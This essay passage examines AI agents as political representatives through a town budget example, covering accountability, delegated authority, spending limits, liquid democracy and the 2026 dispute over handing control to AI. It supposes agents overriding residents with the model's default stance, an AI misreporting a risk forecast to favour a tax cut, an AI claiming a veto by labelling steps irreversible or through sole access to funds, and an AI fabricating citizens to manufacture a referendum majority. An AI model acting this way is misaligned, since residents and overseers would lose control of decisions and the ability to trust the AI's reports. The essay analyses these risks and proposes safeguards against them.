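The prior is the model's assumption about people in general. The weight λ is zero if the person tells the agent nothing and rises to one if they tell it everything. Explaining oneself takes effort, so each person decides how much to reveal. Nobody reveals everything, because in the model that would take infinite effort. The group's decision is the average of the agents' requests.

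Suppose two residents are deciding how much the town should spend on library books, and the agents use a model in which people want $5,000. The table uses the cost formula from the paper's simulations, with money in thousands of dollars.

| What the two residents want | Decision in person | Decision through agents |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 and $2,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $8,000 and $8,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
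| $8,000 and $5,500 | $6,750 | about $6,200 |

Residents who disagree have a strong incentive to explain themselves to their agents, since each wants to stop the other from moving the decision. Their agents' errors also cancel out because the two residents are equally far from the prior. When residents agree, each leaves some of the explaining to the other, and the town spends less than either wants. In the last case, the resident who wants $5,500 tells her agent nothing, and the result is still closer to her preferred amount than if both had attended in person. Chen and colleagues find more generally that using agents can benefit people whose views are close to the model's and disadvantage people whose views are not.

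The effect can be larger in a yes-or-no vote. Suppose the town's personal agents have information about how 70 per cent of the residents in each group, the sixty and the forty, feel about the tax cut, and none about the other 30 residents.

| What the agents do for the 30 residents | Votes for the tax cut | Votes for the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask them | 60 | 40 |
| Abstain | 42 | 28 |
| Guess at random | 57 | 43 |
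| Follow a default stance that favours the waterworks | 42 | 58 |

Random guesses add noise but leave the majority in place, while a shared default stance reverses the result. The reversal would occur whenever the agents lacked the views of more than one in six of the sixty. Average accuracy would not reveal the difference, because random guessing and the default stance could produce similar numbers of wrong votes, as they do in the table (15 and 18).

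In the last row, the agents override 18 residents who want the tax cut, as a trustee might. But nobody appointed the agents as trustees, and the residents believe the agents are their delegates. The usual arguments for a trustee do not apply either, because an agent's default stance may reflect only how the developer trained the model. Even if the waterworks is the better choice, the agents did not base their choice on knowledge of the pipes.

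Even a good delegate sometimes has to guess. A human delegate who knows that Ana has always voted to repair public buildings can reasonably infer that she would vote to repair the waterworks. That inference is based on Ana's own views, and she could say where it went wrong. An AI agent's guess might instead come from the model's defaults, and a developer can test for this by running the agent again without Ana's profile. If the answer changes, it depended on something about her. If it stays the same, either Ana happens to agree with the default or the agent has used the default in place of her view, so the agent should ask her.

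A town could ask those 30 residents about the tax cut in a single message, and Habermolt's topic interviews suggest that asking brings out views that a stored profile misses. If some don't reply, abstaining is safer than following the default, but abstaining works well only if the agents know the views of both sides equally well. Suppose they know the views of 36 of the sixty and 38 of the forty. If the rest abstain, the waterworks wins by 38 to 36, even though every agent that voted followed its resident's wishes.

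## Who sets an AI representative's discretion and holds it to account

Discretion is a representative's freedom to decide by its own judgment. A personal agent that votes according to its model's default stance is using discretion that nobody gave it. Rehfeld's distinctions describe whose judgment a representative uses, but not who may make that choice. The obvious candidates are the people the representative acts for, who can grant discretion, limit it and take it back.

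Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, describe an established principle of delegated authority, under which a delegate gains no entitlement of its own and only exercises one that its principal already holds. They apply it to AI agents that use websites for people, but it also limits what a town's residents can delegate to an AI representative. The residents can let an AI set their budget because the budget is theirs to set, but no majority of them could authorise it to divert the next town's water.

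### Choosing a representative who already agrees

*A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (Mansbridge, 2008) contrasts two ways of getting a representative to serve people's aims. Under the sanctions model, people assume the representative's interests conflict with theirs, so they watch her closely and punish bad behaviour. Under the selection model, they look for someone who already wants what they want, for reasons of her own, and then spend little effort on watching her. A town that wants clean water might use selection by hiring an engineer who has campaigned for it all her life.

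Selection requires candidates who share the voters' goals and have a reputation for competence and honesty that voters can verify. Its advantage is greatest when the representative will face decisions nobody can predict, must act flexibly, and is hard to monitor.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes two senses of accountability in Mansbridge's work. Accountability can mean punishing a representative for wrongdoing, or it can mean that the representative explains what she did and why. The explanation may go one way, as when the US Supreme Court publishes an opinion, or both sides may ask and answer questions to find out whether they still want the same things. Mansbridge accepts that real systems always mix selection with sanctions, and recommends selection at the core with sanctions at the edges.

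### What works on an AI that a company built

The threat of replacement may not change how an AI behaves, so most sanctions have to apply to the people responsible for it. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane identified seven ways to constrain international bodies that voters cannot remove, and the town could adapt all of them.

| Type of accountability | What the town could do |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Narrow what the AI may spend without asking |
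| Supervisory | Let a water regulator review its decisions |
| Fiscal | Hold back part of the supplier's fee |
| Legal | Take the supplier to court |
| Market | Buy from a competitor |
| Peer | Have another town's engineers check the forecasts |
| Public reputational | Publish the forecasts that turned out wrong |

Narrowing the AI's permissions affects the AI directly, while the other measures mostly affect a company that can retrain it. The company will respond to whatever the penalty is based on. If it loses the contract when residents dislike a budget, it has a reason to train the AI to propose popular budgets, which would reproduce the pandering that economists model in elected officials. A fee based on the accuracy of the forecasts avoids this problem, but the town would need several years of results to calculate it.

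Selection seems more promising, because a town can test an AI more thoroughly than any human candidate. It can give each product the records of a thousand past repair decisions, compare its forecasts with what happened, and repeat the test with different wording. But those records may have been in the AI's training data, and the reputation it earns lasts only until the supplier updates the model, because the updated model is no longer the one the town chose. The town should insist on a new test before any update takes effect.

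It would also be choosing a company, whose aims may differ from the residents'. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that AI companies could use their products to "brainwash" their users, and that the companies' governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny".

An AI representative's clearest advantage over a politician is in accounting for its decisions. It can explain the budget to each of 100 residents and answer their questions at any hour. A fluent explanation may not describe what produced the decision, but an auditor can check it by running the AI again with different inspection records, which isn't possible with a human official.

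### Instructions, limits and recall

The strictest arrangement gives the AI binding instructions and lets the residents dismiss it at any time. Software can enforce the instructions more reliably than the oaths that medieval towns demanded of their deputies. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that operate on blockchains (shared digital ledgers). In its model, a permission policy allows or blocks each transaction. The policy can include a spending limit and an expiry date, after which the agent cannot spend anything, however good its reasons. The town could let its AI spend up to $5,000 on any one repair until 31 December.

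A spending limit backed by the power to recall the AI works if residents can foresee what the AI will need to do and will notice in time when it goes wrong. If a water main bursts and the $8,000 repair exceeds the limit, the AI must wait for a vote while the street floods. The limit also doesn't prevent harm from spending too little. An AI that neglected maintenance would stay within its limit every year, and residents might recall it only after the pipes were beyond repair.

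### Votes on values, judgment on facts

Residents could instead decide what matters and leave the AI to work out how to achieve it. Suppose the tax cut is worth $1,500 to each household now, a failure of the waterworks would cost each household $8,000 later, and stopping the payments raises the chance of failure from 5 to 30 per cent. That 25-point increase makes the expected loss $2,000 per household, so an AI that weighed present and future money equally would continue the payments. But if the residents voted to count a future dollar as 70 cents, the loss would count as $1,400 and the AI would make the tax cut. The AI would be acting as a trustee in judging the risk to the waterworks, but as a delegate in using the residents' value for future money.

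The arrangement depends on honest forecasts, and it is weakest when a decision is close. In this example, with equal weights, the tax cut wins if stopping the payments raises the risk by less than 18.75 percentage points. An AI that favoured the cut could make it win by reporting an increase of 18 points instead of 25, and nobody could tell from one town's pipes which figure was right.

Facts and values can also be hard to separate. The chance of "failure" depends on whether a day of brown water counts, so an AI that defines the word decides part of what the residents were supposed to decide. The residents should agree on the definition before they see any forecast.

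### Advice before action

If an AI publishes its forecast, recommends a budget and then follows the vote, residents can use its forecast and advice and still make the final decision. They need time to read the advice, which they will not have when a water main bursts at night. They also need to pay attention. Few Habermolt users revised what their agents had submitted, so a town that treated silence as consent would probably approve nearly everything its AI proposed.

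An adviser can also shape the vote that it later obeys. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI drafts a harsh immigration law, gathers signatures for a referendum and fills online forums with posts from invented citizens. The law passes with 58 per cent of the vote. Every rule that follows votes has this weakness, because a delegate that obeys a manufactured majority serves whoever manufactured it. Altman proposes watermarks on AI-made content, AI platforms run in the public interest, and independent audits. The town could also use one system to give advice and another to carry out the result, and publish the opponents' forecast beside the AI's.

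### Supermajorities for steps that nobody can undo

A town might let a simple majority decide anything it could reverse the next year, but require two thirds for anything permanent. A 60 percent majority could then replant the flower beds but not sell the reservoir. Requiring two thirds is worthwhile if mistakenly delaying a permanent change would do less harm than mistakenly making it.

Delay can be irreversible too. Suppose the only way to save the waterworks is to lay a new pipeline through an old wood. Felling the trees is irreversible, so the plan needs 67 votes. If it gets only 60, the town permanently loses its waterworks. Someone must also decide which steps are irreversible, and an AI with that job could give itself a veto by applying the label freely.

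The rule is most useful when the town is deciding whether to give an AI powers that the town could never take back. If the town keeps those powers, it can still hand them over later.

### Liquid democracy

In liquid democracy, each person can either vote or pass the vote to someone else, on every topic or only some, and can take it back at any time. The recipient can also pass it on. Germany's Pirate Party has used software of this kind for its internal decisions. If an AI could receive votes, Ana could give it her vote on the waterworks and keep her vote on taxes. Each resident would then choose her own mixture of delegate and trustee.

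The system relies on people to recognise competence and to spread their votes widely. Suppose 45 of 100 residents gave their votes on the waterworks to the same AI, which voted to keep up the payments, while the other 55 split 33 to 22 in favour of the tax cut. The payments would continue by 67 votes to 33. But if the 45 were divided in the same proportion as their neighbours, 27 of them would have wanted the cut. Those 45 did at least choose this arrangement, unlike people whose agents fall back on a default stance without telling them, and they could withdraw their votes next time.

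Sensible individual choices can also make the group less accurate. In the jury theorem example, each of the 101 voters would be right more often by copying an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time. But if they all gave it their votes, the group's accuracy would fall from 98 per cent to 90.

### Cloud Voting

*Cloud Voting* (Gersbach and Kolleck, 2026) proposes that turnout determine whether a citizen panel or parliament decides certain yes-or-no questions. A random draw selects the panel, and each member chooses whether to vote. The majority of those who vote makes one recommendation, and parliament makes its own. A constitutional rule, fixed in advance, states which recommendation becomes policy at each level of turnout. The "cloud" is the temporary group of citizens who take part.

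In the model, people have more reason to study an issue that affects them strongly, and those who have studied it are more likely to vote. High turnout therefore suggests both that the issue is important and that the panel's majority is reliable. Parliament knows how important the issue is and has useful evidence about the right policy, but it may be biased towards one side.

The town could put its AI in parliament's place. The best rule would then depend on the AI's bias, as the table shows with invented figures. The moderately biased AI follows its bias on small issues and the evidence on large ones.

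| Turnout | Panel is right | Unbiased AI is right | Better choice | Moderately biased AI is right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | 75% | AI | 50% | Panel |
| Medium | 65% | 75% | AI | 73% | AI |
| High | 80% | 75% | Panel | 75% | Panel |

If the AI is unbiased, one turnout threshold is enough, with the AI deciding below it and the panel above it. Gersbach and Kolleck prove that with moderate bias, it can be best for authority to pass from the panel to the AI and back again as turnout rises, though a single threshold sometimes remains best. The double switch can arise because high turnout indicates a large issue, and the AI also performs better on large issues. If the bias is so strong that parliament always ignores the AI's evidence, the panel should decide whenever anybody votes.

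Choosing the more reliable side at each level of turnout never does worse, on average, than always choosing the same side. But this assumes that people vote as they would without the rule. It also assumes that everyone shares the same goal and disagrees only about how to reach it, which is untrue of residents who weigh present and future money differently.

When members' goals differ, some can gain by not voting. In a panel of 50, for example, 30 members might want the tax cut and 20 oppose it, with the AI deciding whenever fewer than 35 vote. The cut wins if everyone votes, but if the 20 opponents stay away, turnout falls to 30 and the AI takes over and continues the payments. Low turnout may also mean that the people most affected, such as the household in debt, were working that evening.

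### What the law asks of an agent

Courts have long experience with people who act for others. The third Restatement of Agency, a summary of US common law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, gives a human agent these main duties:

- to stay within the authority that the principal has granted and follow lawful instructions
- to put the principal's interests first, without secret profits or undisclosed work for the other side
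- to act with normal care and competence
- to pass on facts that the principal would want to know
- to keep proper accounts

With narrow exceptions, the principal can revoke the agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to, although breaking the promise may lead to a claim for damages.

Under these duties, an agent is a delegate who must normally follow an instruction it thinks unwise, but must also warn of the danger. The town's AI would have to hand over the inspection records and then make the tax cut. In trust law, a trustee who manages an inheritance follows the terms of the trust instead of the heir's orders. A town that wanted its AI to resist future majorities would need something closer to a trust or a constitution.

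The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so an agent's duties fall on people and companies. Loyalty is the hardest duty to apply to a whole population. An agent who serves people with opposed interests generally needs their informed consent, and a shared model serves both the sixty people on one side and the forty on the other. Giving each person a separate agent does not fully solve this, since the same company may supply all 100 agents and so work for both sides in every vote.

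An agent may need permission from others besides its principal. Pattison and colleagues describe a case between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity in which a preliminary injunction suggests that an agent needs authorisation from the website as well as the user. They argue that websites should usually admit a person's agent, provided it discloses whom it acts for. Disclosure would be essential in a public consultation, where organisers must be able to tell 100 residents from one resident with 100 agents.

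### Whether citizens want delegates or trustees

People disagree about how much discretion representatives should have. *Citizens' Preferences for Representation Styles* (Martini and Marzi, 2026) analysed a survey of about 15,000 people in eight European countries. The survey asked what members of parliament should do when they disagree with their party's voters, on a scale from 0 (follow the voters) to 10 (follow their own judgment). Among respondents, 42 per cent leaned towards a delegate, 43 per cent towards a trustee, and about 15 per cent chose the midpoint. Many answers were at the extremes of the scale.

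In Belgium, 52 per cent leaned towards delegates, while in the United Kingdom 56 per cent favoured trustees. An earlier British study found more support for delegates. The wording may explain part of the difference, because some surveys ask about voters in general rather than a party's own voters.

Satisfaction with democracy had the strongest association with people's answers. After the researchers accounted for education, ideology and other factors, the most satisfied people scored about one point closer to the trustee end than the least satisfied. Supporters of populist parties scored 0.6 points closer to the delegate end than supporters of mainstream parties. Whether someone's own party was in government made no clear difference.

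The respondents came from an opt-in panel, and the survey cannot show whether satisfaction makes people more willing to grant discretion. It was also about politicians, so it applies to AI only by analogy. If the analogy holds, people give more freedom to institutions they think work well, and a new AI system has no record for them to judge. A town could start with narrow permissions and widen them as the forecasts proved accurate. Personal agents could give each resident the style of representation she prefers, but a shared model must use one style for everybody.

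### The rules that developers have published

In practice, AI companies set most of the limits on their models' discretion. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from 29 October 2026, says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The document now lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

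According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers. A chain of command determines which instructions apply when they conflict. The model may also use earlier conversations and other context to work out what people intend.

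For a single user, this describes a delegate that fills gaps in its instructions within fixed limits. It is less helpful for a population. A chain of command can rank a town council above a resident, but the sixty and the forty have equal rank, so the council or the developer must still choose an aggregation rule.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version close to the old one in practice and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases. Publishing a rule also does not ensure that models follow it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news article that cites Reuters, reports that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

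The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude gives the highest priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it, and people must be able to correct it. Claude may openly refuse a task it considers wrong, but it may not use deception or sabotage, or resist correction.

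Such a rule lets an AI refuse an order but not prevent others from carrying it out. The town's AI could decline to make the tax cut, but it could not stop the residents from making it themselves. If only the AI has access to the town's bank account, however, its refusal works as a veto, so the town needs a way to make payments without the AI.

### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies have argued in public about how much authority people should ever hand over to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. They think refusing becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person. Supporters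 point to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show that they are safer.

Mills also cited Amodei's past remarks. Amodei had said that people should hand decisions to AI where lives and safety are at stake, but that they would often want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward.

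Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He thought automating particular tasks, such as driving or designing a cancer drug, was clearly desirable in many cases, but accepted that some uses might need limits, including using AI to build more powerful AI.

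Amodei's rivals also defend human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, goes further and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei accuses unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans.

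Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, thinks much of the industry shares a "silent consensus" that AI will take control. He told an audience at Harvard that people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). An employee of a large AI lab similarly told Teslo that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome but that he could see no other (*Handing over humanity*, 2026).

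Critics doubt Amodei's denials. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stands by its report. Amodei's distinction fits what he said about safety-critical cases, since a person can want AI to drive cars without wanting it to govern. It fits the essay's example less well, because distributing a society's resources is governing. However, he offered that example only as a possibility and suggested that the AI's choices could derive from human values.

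Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that all the companies reject a handover without having a better plan. He says every alternative he knows of is at least as bad as a handover, except not building superintelligent AI.

The comparison with self-driving cars supports less than its advocates want. Nearly everyone agrees that a car should arrive without a crash, and crash statistics show how well it does. The town's residents disagree about what their budget is for, so no safety record could show that an AI had chosen correctly between the sixty and the forty. Amodei's line between tasks and governance is useful here but would be hard to draw. Scheduling pump repairs is a task and refusing a tax cut is governance, but deciding which street gets new pipes first has elements of both.

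People could also lose control without deciding to give it up. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within twenty years nobody will understand how finance, politics or science works. If the AI set the town's budget for that long, the residents might still have the right to dismiss it but have nobody who could replace it. Paying a treasurer to prepare a rival budget each year would look wasteful while the AI performed well, but the residents would then have someone who could take over if they dismissed the AI.
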